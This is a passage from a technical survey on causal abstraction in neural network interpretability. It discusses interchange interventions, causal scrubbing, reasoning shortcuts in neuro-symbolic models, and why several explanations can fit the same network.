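Interchange interventions give the same result. On the first two inputs, both mappings have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Adding (0, 1) gives nine pairs of base and source inputs. The mapping to X2 fails on the three pairs with (0, 1) as the source, so its IIA falls to 67%, while the mapping to X1 stays at 100%.

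The third input, (0, 1), refutes the claim about X2 but does not establish the claim about X1. Four rules fit the first two inputs: copy X1, copy X2, return 1 if both are 1, and return 1 if either is 1. The third input rules out the second and fourth. Only (1, 0) can show that the model copies X1 rather than checking whether both are 1.

Jørgensen rejects the defence that the mapping to X2 is valid as long as the other inputs never occur, because interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its output so that they can predict what it will do on new inputs. When a participant in the discussion suggested attaching the condition X1 = X2 to the explanation, Jørgensen agreed that the predictions would then be correct, but not that the explanation would be a good one. The two inputs do support the weaker claim that the value X1 and X2 share determines the output. This claim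 is true and doesn't attribute the output to either variable in particular.

### What has to be assumed about untested inputs

Enlarging the support does not by itself solve the problem the puzzle raises. Suppose a high-level model is an abstraction of a network on inputs 1 to n. We can always describe a second network that behaves identically on those inputs, even under intervention, but returns a different output on input n + 1. The abstraction holds for both networks on the first n inputs but fails for the second network on the next one. Jørgensen and a commenter each gave a construction of this kind. Jørgensen finds the result unsurprising and thinks researchers should work out which assumptions would exclude such cases.

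The argument covers only what happens when the two networks run on the first n inputs. Their weights differ, so someone who could read the weights might notice the extra mechanism. Researchers run tests because this is rarely possible in a large network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that even testing every input would not be enough without a restriction on the alignment map. They conclude that causal abstraction needs assumptions about how networks encode information. Those assumptions address a different gap from the one in Jørgensen's puzzle, where the mapping is about as simple as possible and the inputs cause the problem.

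*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) ranks abstractions by the environments in which they must be valid, where an environment is a probability distribution over the variables determined outside the model. The strictest kind must hold in every one of infinitely many environments. Even this requirement excludes the mapping to X2 only if X1 and X2 can differ in at least one of them.

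A further assumption concerns what counts as changing a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates it with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes to 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. Because she accepts an experiment only when A stays the same, as she predicted, no experiment can prove her wrong.

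They prove that several reasonable-sounding requirements for matching real actions to interventions in a model jointly lead to this circularity. To make a causal model testable, we have to give up at least one of them. For example, we can require every action to change only a single variable, and reject the model if an action has effects that no such change could produce. Or we can count only the simplest action that brings about the desired value as an intervention.

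Whether a model is correct can depend on this choice. In one of their examples, a figure moves to one of six positions. Positions 1, 3 and 5 give a reward and the others give a penalty. A simplified model records only whether the figure goes left (positions 1 to 3) or right (positions 4 to 6), and predicts a two-in-three chance of reward for going left. This is correct if "go left" means picking one of the three left positions at random. If it means taking the fewest steps, the model is wrong, because the figure always ends up at position 2 and gets a penalty.

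Editing a prompt raises the same difficulty. Someone can make a film review negative by replacing its adjectives, inserting "not", or describing a different film. If these edits affect a language model differently, a claim about the effect of changing "sentiment" is incomplete unless it specifies which edits count. Jørgensen and colleagues add that the assumptions must cover all possible actions, not only those in the data, and argue that causal abstraction otherwise rests on an infinite regress. Interventions on hidden states are more explicit because the researcher specifies which coordinates to replace, but the alignment map that defines those coordinates is also a rule for what counts as changing the variable.

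### Misread digits that add up correctly

Neuro-symbolic AI researchers have studied a closely related problem in detail. A neuro-symbolic predictor combines a neural network that recognises concepts, such as the digits in two images, with a symbolic rule that computes a label from them, such as their sum. Developers usually train the network on the labels alone, because labelling every concept is expensive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts, in which such a predictor gets the labels right by recognising the wrong concepts.

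The parallel with causal abstraction is close. The rule corresponds to the high-level model, and the part that recognises concepts corresponds to the alignment map. In both cases the score depends only on the final answer, so an intermediate error goes undetected if the rule cancels it out.

Suppose the training data contain two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both right. To see which additional data would expose it, write e(d) for the error in reading the digit d. A correct sum for the pair (a, b) requires

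e(a) + e(b) = 0.

In the example, e(4) = −1 and e(5) = +1, so the errors cancel. Adding the pair (4, 4) would require 2·e(4) = 0, so the network would have to read 4 correctly, and therefore 5 as well. The pairs (2, 3), (3, 4) and (2, 4) together also rule out cancelling errors, without pairing a digit with itself, because three errors can't each be the negative of the other two unless they are all zero.

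The number of examples matters less than which combinations they contain. Suppose someone trains a network to add two digits, using every pair of one even digit and one odd digit. The network can read each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on, and still get every training sum right. The mistake shows when it adds two even digits, because the total is 2 too high.

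This reasoning assumes that the network processes each image separately and in the same way. A network that processes both images together could compute the sum and then predict any two digits that add up to it. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti et al., 2026) describes a network that labels every pair with a sum of 10 as 8 and 2. No selection of pairs would expose this, because the predicted digits always have the right sum.

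A little direct supervision helps in that case. Galván-López and colleagues gave their system one labelled image of each digit and trained it on sums of two digits that were both even or both odd. When tested on pairs of one even and one odd digit, it recognised 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched for suitable digits without labelled images. They also changed how the search works, and they attribute the gain to both changes together.

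For some rules, complete coverage cannot expose confused concepts, even if the network reads each concept separately. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other still stops at the right times in every possible scene. Under a different rule, such as one that lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency, the confusion becomes dangerous because the ambulance would drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Training on both rules together would expose the mistake, as would labels for pedestrians.

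According to Marconato and colleagues, if the rule assigns the same label to two different combinations of concepts, and the network is flexible enough to learn any reading, then even unlimited, perfectly labeled data do not determine the concepts. Whether a shortcut is possible depends on the rule, the coverage of the training data, the readings the network can learn, and the training objective.

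The problem gets worse when the network also has to learn the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the label records whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data include every combination of even and odd except an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can then represent even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct label for the three combinations in the data, but −1 instead of 1 for the missing one. Adding the missing combination rules out subtraction, but the network still doesn't have to recognise individual digits, because the label depends only on whether each is even or odd.

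Besides comparing labels, an interpretability researcher can use interchange interventions to test combinations that the data lack. Suppose a network holds two digits separately and adds them, and we test the first misreading on it. With (4, 5) as the base and (3, 2) as the source, swapping in the source's first digit makes the network return 3 + 5 = 8. Under the misreading, the result would be 1 + 6 = 7, so the test rules it out. But a mapping that adds 1 to every digit in the first position and subtracts 1 from every digit in the second would pass all swaps between these inputs. To catch it, the inputs must include a digit that appears in both positions, and we must require the mapping to read that digit the same way in each.

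### What to hold out

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises the possibility that a variable exists only on the narrow range of inputs used to find it, and notes that this risk grows as search methods become more powerful. Researchers can check for this by testing on inputs that differ from the training inputs in a specific way, and each kind of difference reveals a different shortcut.

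| What is new in the test | Shortcut it can catch | Shortcut that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of base and source | A map that memorised individual pairs | A map that recognises each input |
| Templates | A map that depends on particular wording or token positions | A map that looks up familiar names |
| Values, such as names | A map that looks up familiar names | A direction that also separates unfamiliar words |
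| Combinations of familiar values | Credit for the wrong one of two variables that always varied together | A confusion that never changes the answer |
| Domain, such as another currency or language | A variable that is narrower than its description | A mechanism that matches the claim in both domains |

Holding out random pairs is the weakest requirement. If we set aside a tenth of the pairs in a task with 1,000 inputs, each input appears as the base in about 900 training pairs and as the source in about 900 more. The map has therefore been trained on both members of nearly every test pair. It is better to divide the inputs first and form pairs only within each part.

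Testing on new values can expose memorisation, as new names did for the non-linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. But such tests cannot detect a map that combines two directions when both generalise to new words, as with the parasite feature for topic and sentiment.

Jørgensen's puzzle requires new combinations, which often take deliberate effort to create. If a dataset contains only positive sentences about concerts and negative ones about food, a random split leaves topic and sentiment correlated in both halves, so the researcher has to write negative sentences about concerts. For the same reason, a confidence interval computed on one fixed distribution gives no information about combinations that the distribution excludes.

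Failure in a new domain is harder to interpret, because the network may be the part that failed. If it still answers correctly but the swaps no longer work, it probably uses a different mechanism there, or the map fitted something specific to the old domain. If it answers incorrectly, the claim about how it solves the task may still be true wherever it does solve it. (Further training raises a separate question, since it changes the network and not just the inputs.)

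### Predicting when a model will be right

Knowing a network's mechanism can also help predict its mistakes. If a model gets familiar inputs right by computing a certain variable, its answer to an unfamiliar input should be more trustworthy when it also computes that variable for that input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

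Huang and colleagues first used distributed alignment search (DAS) with linear maps to locate variables on ordinary inputs. In indirect object identification, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. To predict whether the model had answered an unfamiliar sentence correctly, they copied that sentence's value of the variable into several sentences the model had already answered correctly. If the model answered the unfamiliar sentence with the second name, it should now answer the other sentences with their second names too. The more often this happens, the more likely the original answer is to be right. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

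This method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires running the model many times. Value probing, which needs less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. The baselines were the model's own confidence in its answer and linear probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The experiments covered five tasks: indirect object identification, judging whether a price lies between two bounds (PriceTag), recalling facts (RAVEL), answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and following an instruction (UnlearnHP). Each task had two kinds of unfamiliar input, chosen because they made the model less accurate. The scores below are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, on test sets with equal numbers of each.

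| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object identification, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
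| UnlearnHP, rephrased template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of the ten settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than the earlier methods. It had no such lead on ordinary inputs, where it scored 0.91 for PriceTag and the probe on the last prompt token scored 0.96. The probe fell to 0.63 when the currency changed, so it had evidently learned something that distinguished right from wrong answers only in the original format.

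Probing the causal variable itself was not enough either. For PriceTag, that probe also scored 0.96 on ordinary inputs but fell to 0.69 with the new currency, so the advantage of counterfactual simulation did not come only from choosing the right location. Counterfactual simulation also tests whether the rest of the network can use the value, by inserting it into other inputs and observing the answer.

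Huang and colleagues also compared each map's IIA on ordinary inputs with how well the map predicted correctness. The two generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some maps in early layers had a high IIA but still predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not it answers correctly. They recommend choosing the map that predicts correctness better when two maps have a similar IIA.

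This is good evidence that the variables matter beyond the inputs used to find them. It is weaker evidence that each variable has the meaning the algorithm gives it, since a coordinate could predict success by combining the intended variable with something else. Repeating the experiment with a deliberately false algorithm would help test this. If a parasite feature with the same IIA predicted correctness equally well, good predictions would not be evidence for the true algorithm over the false one.

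### Different algorithms on different inputs

Counterfactual simulation assumes that a model that solves a task does so in one systematic way. A network may instead handle different inputs in different ways. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) therefore builds a high-level model from several simpler ones, each applying only to its own part of the input support.

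They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could perfectly add three numbers x, y and z from 1 to 10. For each layer, they tested whether the network held each number separately, had already added two of them, or had only the total. Up to layer 4, maps could locate each number separately. By layer 11, only the total remained. In the layers between, every informative hypothesis was partly right. Of the hypotheses that two numbers had already been added, x + y fit best, probably because GPT-2 reads left to right and can't use z when it processes y.

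An IIA of 70% in such a layer could mean that the algorithm describes 70% of what happens on every input, or that it describes some inputs perfectly and others not at all. To find out which, Pîslar and colleagues recorded whether swaps between each pair of the 1,000 inputs succeeded under each hypothesis.

1. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%.
2. For each hypothesis, start with the inputs that have the most successful swaps and keep adding inputs until the average would fall below the minimum.
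3. Assign the largest resulting group to its hypothesis and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs, and leave any that no hypothesis can explain to a trivial model that claims only that the network computes the answer.

The trivial model always fits, so using it for every input would maximize IIA. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the share of inputs that receive a more informative explanation. In layer 7 of the adding network, combinations of hypotheses were stronger than single ones when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, a single hypothesis could cover every input, so combining hypotheses had no advantage.

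They found the same pattern in a network that evaluates logical expressions such as "not (x and not y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100% IIA in layer 10, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of hypotheses covered 75% and another covered 88%.

However, smaller groups bring back Jørgensen's puzzle. Suppose z is 3 for every input in a group. If the network has added x and y, a swap should produce the source's x + y plus the base's z. Under the trivial hypothesis, it should produce the source's total. These are the same number because z is always 3, so swaps within the group cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. If researchers choose a group because its swaps succeed, the swaps may have succeeded because of this kind of uniformity, so researchers should report how much each variable varies within the group.

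The groups also need a description that does not depend on the test results. "The network adds x and y first when x is at most 3" predicts which inputs will behave that way, unlike a list of inputs on which the swaps succeeded. In these two tasks the researchers could test every input, but for ordinary text they would need a rule that assigns new inputs to groups, such as the classifier in *Bucketing the Good Apples*.

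### Naming the quantity and the conditions for transfer

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (February 2026) argued that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers do not say precisely what they have measured. They want each claim to specify its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question; its intervention class, the set of changes the claim is about; its equivalence class, all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well; and the conditions under which it transfers to new settings.

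Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a hidden state, that shows a correlation. If replacing the hidden state makes the model refuse more often, that shows a causal effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). Joshi and colleagues also consider which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with, and they regard such questions as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

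That seems too pessimistic for a specified change to a frozen network. A researcher can run the same prompt again, replace the hidden state, and see whether the model refuses. The researcher still won't know whether the change altered the intended concept, or whether it would have the same effect on other prompts.

The equivalence class is the most useful of the four for Jørgensen's puzzle. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), it contains all four rules that fit, and the evidence doesn't support choosing "copy X2" over the others. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case with sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't recover either one separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near.

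Some researchers take a more pragmatic view and consider a method worth using if it improves a measurable result. Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods can work, but argue that causal inference helps determine when their success should generalize. A stronger objection is that nobody can list every explanation compatible with tests on a large language model. Researchers can still identify the most plausible alternatives and include inputs on which their predictions differ, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the puzzle.

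For PriceTag, a complete claim might be about the share of prompts on which the answer changes as predicted when the researcher swaps the coordinates for "the price is above the lower bound". The claim would cover prices from 0 to 20 in one template. One rival would be a variable that records only whether the final answer is yes. A price above both bounds can rule out this rival, because the price is above the lower bound but the answer is no. The researcher might then predict that the result transfers to prices in lira but not to prices written out in words, and test both predictions.

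## When several algorithms or several criteria pass on the same network

To compare rival explanations, researchers need a standard for when an explanation passes. Interchange interventions are one of the standards in use, and each standard accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Even under a single standard, several algorithms can pass on the same network. Sometimes at least one of them is false, but they may also all be true descriptions of the same computation.

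### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test in which the researcher makes only replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is true, then measures how much of the network's performance remains. Interchange interventions, by contrast, try to change the network's answer.

In Redwood Research's example of causal scrubbing, the input contains three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D checks whether at least one of these is true. The third number and another component, C, are supposed to be irrelevant.

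1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), where A, B and D should all be true.
2. Start near the output. Choose at random an input on which D should have the same value, such as (2, 9, 1), where A should be false and B true.
3. Move back one step, with (2, 9, 1) as the new reference. Take A's first number from an input such as (1, 8, 0), where it is not above 3, and B's second number from an input such as (0, 5, 2), where it is.
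4. For everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, including C and the other numbers that A and B receive, use values from random inputs.
5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and record its performance on the reference input. Repeat many times and average.

If the hypothesis is true, the network should still perform as it does on (5, 6, 7), although none of that input's numbers remain. Redwood Research reports the result as

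performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss),

where loss measures the network's error and shuffled loss is its error when someone randomly reassigns the correct answers.

They applied the test to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Their hypothesis named three attention heads and what each one checks. With an added account of how two of the heads do this, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the model's performance. It recovered 84% with an account of the third head instead, and 72% with both accounts. A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. In a two-layer language model, their first account of how the model continues repeated text recovered only 35%. They raised this to 86%, mostly by letting information flow through more pathways.

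Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it makes explanations look bad. Shlegeris thinks they look bad because they are unimpressive.

Scrubbing uses activations from other inputs because setting a component to zero tests a different claim. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with ones from other capital questions had almost no effect. These activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depends on this constant signal, but there is no sign that the signal carries information about any particular city.

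### Locally consistent abstraction

Another criterion checks each step of the computation separately. The essay *Research agenda*, on formalising abstractions of computations, starts from a function τ that translates each state of a computation into a simpler state. The abstraction is consistent if

τ(next state) = simplified step(τ(current state)).

In a network, this means that translating a step's inputs and then applying the algorithm's function must give the same value as running the network's step and then translating the result. For the adding network, the hidden state at L1 must translate to a + b, and the output must equal that value plus c. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only final outputs, so it does not check the translated value at L1.

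Consistency alone is easy to satisfy. The whole computation and a single state that never changes are both consistent abstractions of the computation. The essay therefore suggests also requiring the abstraction to be small and to predict the parts of the output that matter. In a network, one can rule out the single-state abstraction by requiring the algorithm's output to equal the network's output without any translation.

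### Hypotheses on which the criteria disagree

Suppose a network computes a + b at L1 and then adds c. The false hypothesis is that L1 stores a copy of all three numbers, and that the last step receives both this copy and c but adds only the numbers in the copy. Causal scrubbing can replace L1 only with its value on an input that has the same three numbers. The only such input is the original one, so nothing changes and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance. An interchange intervention with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source refutes the hypothesis, because the algorithm returns 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 and the network returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Scrubbing misses the error because it tests only whether values that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable really are, and this hypothesis has no such values.

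Causal scrubbing can also accept a false hypothesis because errors cancel. Suppose the correct answer is "true" for the numbers 4 to 7 and "false" for 0 to 3, but a badly trained network answers "true" for odd numbers. It is right on 0, 2, 5 and 7, so its accuracy is 50%. The false hypothesis is that its answer does not depend on the number. Scrubbing replaces each answer with the network's answer to a random number, which is right half the time. The average accuracy stays at 50% because as many right answers become wrong as wrong answers become right. IIA scores each answer separately, and an algorithm that ignores the number would match this network only half the time.

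One reason to compare averages is that someone who wants to know why a network performs well should not have to explain every random error. But a hypothesis that passes this comparison explains only the average performance, and may get individual answers wrong.

Interchange interventions can accept a hypothesis that scrubbing rejects if the researcher swaps only one variable at a time. Suppose inputs are low, medium or high, and a network has five identical units that are each 1 for medium inputs and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "medium" if at least three units are 1. The false hypothesis is that two units detect "not low", two detect "not high" and one detects "medium", and that the output is "medium" if at least four of these five variables are true.

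When variables are swapped one at a time, IIA is 100%, because changing one unit never changes the network's majority and changing one variable never changes the algorithm's answer. Scrubbing replaces all five units at once. On a medium input, it can take each "not low" unit from a medium or a high input, and each "not high" unit from a medium or a low input, so each of these four units is 1 only half the time. For a majority, the network needs at least two of them to be 1 in addition to the "medium" unit. This happens in 11 of 16 cases, so the network misses 31% of medium inputs. Swapping several variables together also exposes the error. With a low base and a medium source, swapping one "not low" unit and the "medium" unit makes four of the algorithm's variables true, but only two of the network's units are 1.

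A hypothesis can also pass local consistency but fail a swap test, or the reverse. Suppose a network computes x twice and outputs the average of the two copies, and a hypothesis includes only one copy. Every step is consistent on ordinary inputs. But if we run the network on an input of 1 and replace that copy with its value from an input of 5, the output is 3, while the hypothesis predicts 5. Now suppose a hypothesis includes a variable that the output ignores, such as whether x is odd, and assigns it to a unit that is always 0. Swapping the unit's value changes nothing, as predicted. But the hypothesis fails local consistency, because no translation can map a constant 0 to "odd" on some inputs and "even" on others.

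| False or incomplete hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local consistency on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 stores the whole input | Accepts | Reject | Rejects |
| Five identical units have three different roles | Rejects | Accept single swaps, reject some joint swaps | Rejects |
| Only one of two copies matters | Rejects | Reject | Accepts |
| A constant unit records whether x is odd | Accepts | Accept | Rejects |

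Constructive abstraction rejects all four, because it requires every variable to have a translation and to agree after every intervention. Researchers rarely test the full definition in large networks, so it matters which of these weaker tests a claim has passed.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass when researchers can check every candidate. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

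The first search found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label a circuit's neurons with logic gates that fit their activations, or about 45,500 labellings altogether. A separate search started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with 100% IIA. Both algorithms passed, with 159 mappings in total.

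The numbers are large partly because a neuron's label depends on the activation threshold chosen to separate true from false. If a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is and 1.2 when both are, a threshold of 0.25 makes it an OR gate and a threshold of 1 makes it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons, trained on various logic gates. Among networks for which they found an explanation, the median number of explanations rose as the layers grew, from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the gates had to share the neurons, but the decline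 stopped after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts do not show that interventions are uninformative, because the largest ones come from labelling circuits, which involves no interchange interventions. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas of limited depth, and only four passed the IIA test, while labelling circuits gave 114,230 interpretations. The tasks are also tiny. XOR has four inputs, which leaves few cases where two explanations could differ.

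Some of the explanations also differ very little. In a circuit that Méloux and colleagues describe in full, one neuron receives two values, "the inputs are not both true" and "neither input is true". In some of the labellings they list, the neuron is true when at least one of these values is true, and in others it copies the first value. These labels could disagree only if the first value were false and the second true, which no input produces.

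### Which remedies narrow the choice

More interventions can settle that case. Taking the first value from the input (true, true) and the second from (false, false) creates the missing combination. The neuron should then be true under one label and false under the other. Méloux and colleagues define IIA for one variable at a time, so we cannot tell from their count how many mappings would also pass joint swaps. The drawback of joint swaps is that they create states the network never reaches by itself.

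Researchers need to restrict the alignment map, since an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to almost any network that solves the task. But a restriction does not guarantee a single mapping. Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of whole neurons, the strictest map class in common use, and still found 159 mappings. They suggest moving closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for every low-level state and to justify causally whatever they leave out.

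Simplicity does not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity left several candidates, and they question whether one extra node justifies dismissing an entirely different explanation. Simplicity also depends on which gates are available. "A and not B" takes two operations with AND and NOT, but only one if "A without B" is itself a gate.

A researcher who only wants to predict or control the network can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This works only if the explanations are interchangeable for the researcher's purpose, which has to be tested.

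### Different components in language models

Yavuz found a similar result in pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters, where separate groups of neurons could sometimes have the same effect. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the models prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

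Separate groups of neurons can each reverse the answer without the models running two algorithms, because the neurons' effects roughly add up. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 4, any five neurons reverse it, so two separate groups can each do so. If the lead is 6, it takes seven neurons, and two groups of seven must overlap. Yavuz observed this pattern, finding separate groups for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model's lead was below 4, but only 4 of the 13 on which it was larger. However, Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

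In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finding different circuits for rare and common words means that a model processes those words differently. They used five Pythia models and a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should predict D. They ran a circuit-finding algorithm on words of different frequencies, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found for one frequency range also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also succeeded.

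Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of the networks, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts by deleting components, and the same tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still miss small differences, or differences inside a single component.

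They also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides the problem. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and make a poor circuit look complete.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines cases where circuits serve as evidence about a model, but different defensible choices of method produce different circuits. In its functional test, those circuits could not stand in for one another. A claim that different circuits all describe the same mechanism therefore needs its own evidence.

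### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers ask whether two networks work the same way before anyone has described how either works.

Their method creates variants of each network by altering components that do not affect the behaviour of interest. It then checks whether the network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where similarity means how well a linear map can turn one set of hidden states into the other. The score is

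congruity = 1 − |s₁ + s₂ − 1|,

where s₁ is the share of trials in which the first network is closer to its own variant, and s₂ is the same share for the second. If the networks are indistinguishable in this respect, each share should be about one half and the score about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, both shares are 1 and the score is 0.

To test the method on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its elements. They built 100 transformers for each procedure. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

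They then applied the method to indirect object identification, where earlier work had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one across Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the score is reliable, a researcher could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to a much larger one. However, models within a family also share training data and design, which could by themselves make their hidden states similar. Interchange interventions between the models would be a more direct test.

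Sun and Toneva also explain why the equivalence of two networks depends on the level of detail in the interpretation. Every network that solves the task implements an interpretation that specifies only the input and output, while almost no two networks share one that specifies every activation. They call the spread of an interpretation's possible implementations its compression. A claim that two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore needs to include the level of description.

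### Which changes of coordinates keep a concept intact

Two researchers may also choose different coordinates for the same information. Methods that learn a network's concepts often recover a block of several coordinates for each concept without fixing the axes inside the block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, by Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), shows when this ambiguity is harmless. If an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a model and each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to one block, then any invertible change within the blocks preserves the abstraction. So does reordering the coordinates, as long as one tracks which coordinates belong to which concept. Zaghw and colleagues prove that these are the only changes guaranteed to preserve every such abstraction.

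A change that mixes blocks can break the link between a concept and its coordinates. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and replace them with

y₁ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, y₂ = x₂.

No information is lost, but setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ instead of fixing one variable at a constant. Some abstractions still happen to hold after mixing, for example when the added value appears twice and cancels out.

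The map behind the parasite feature, in which gender seemed to control the verb, is another example. If gender and number are separate blocks, the map mixes them, so the theorem does not guarantee that it preserves the meaning of either. But the theorem takes the correct blocks as given and does not show how to find them.

Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct it) trained on artificial data. They translated changes to a concept from one autoencoder to others trained independently, but only to the four of ten that had reconstructed the data accurately. The edited outputs of those four were close to the correct ones, with a normalised error of at most 0.012.

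### When two passing algorithms are both true

Two algorithms can both pass because they describe the same computation in different detail. The ReLU network for hierarchical equality compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. It can also be described accurately as working out whether the left pair matches and combining this with the right pair to get the answer. The second description leaves out one variable, whether the right pair matches. Less detailed descriptions can be more useful. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that cognitive science developed partly from the conviction that intelligent behaviour is often best explained at a higher level of abstraction.

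The number of explanations that pass a test therefore doesn't show whether any of them is a shortcut, because several can be faithful and a single one can pass because its mapping is a shortcut. Méloux and colleagues recognise that explanations at different levels can coexist, and they tried to count only incompatible ones. But their definition also counts the same algorithm at two locations as incompatible, although a network may hold the same value in two places.

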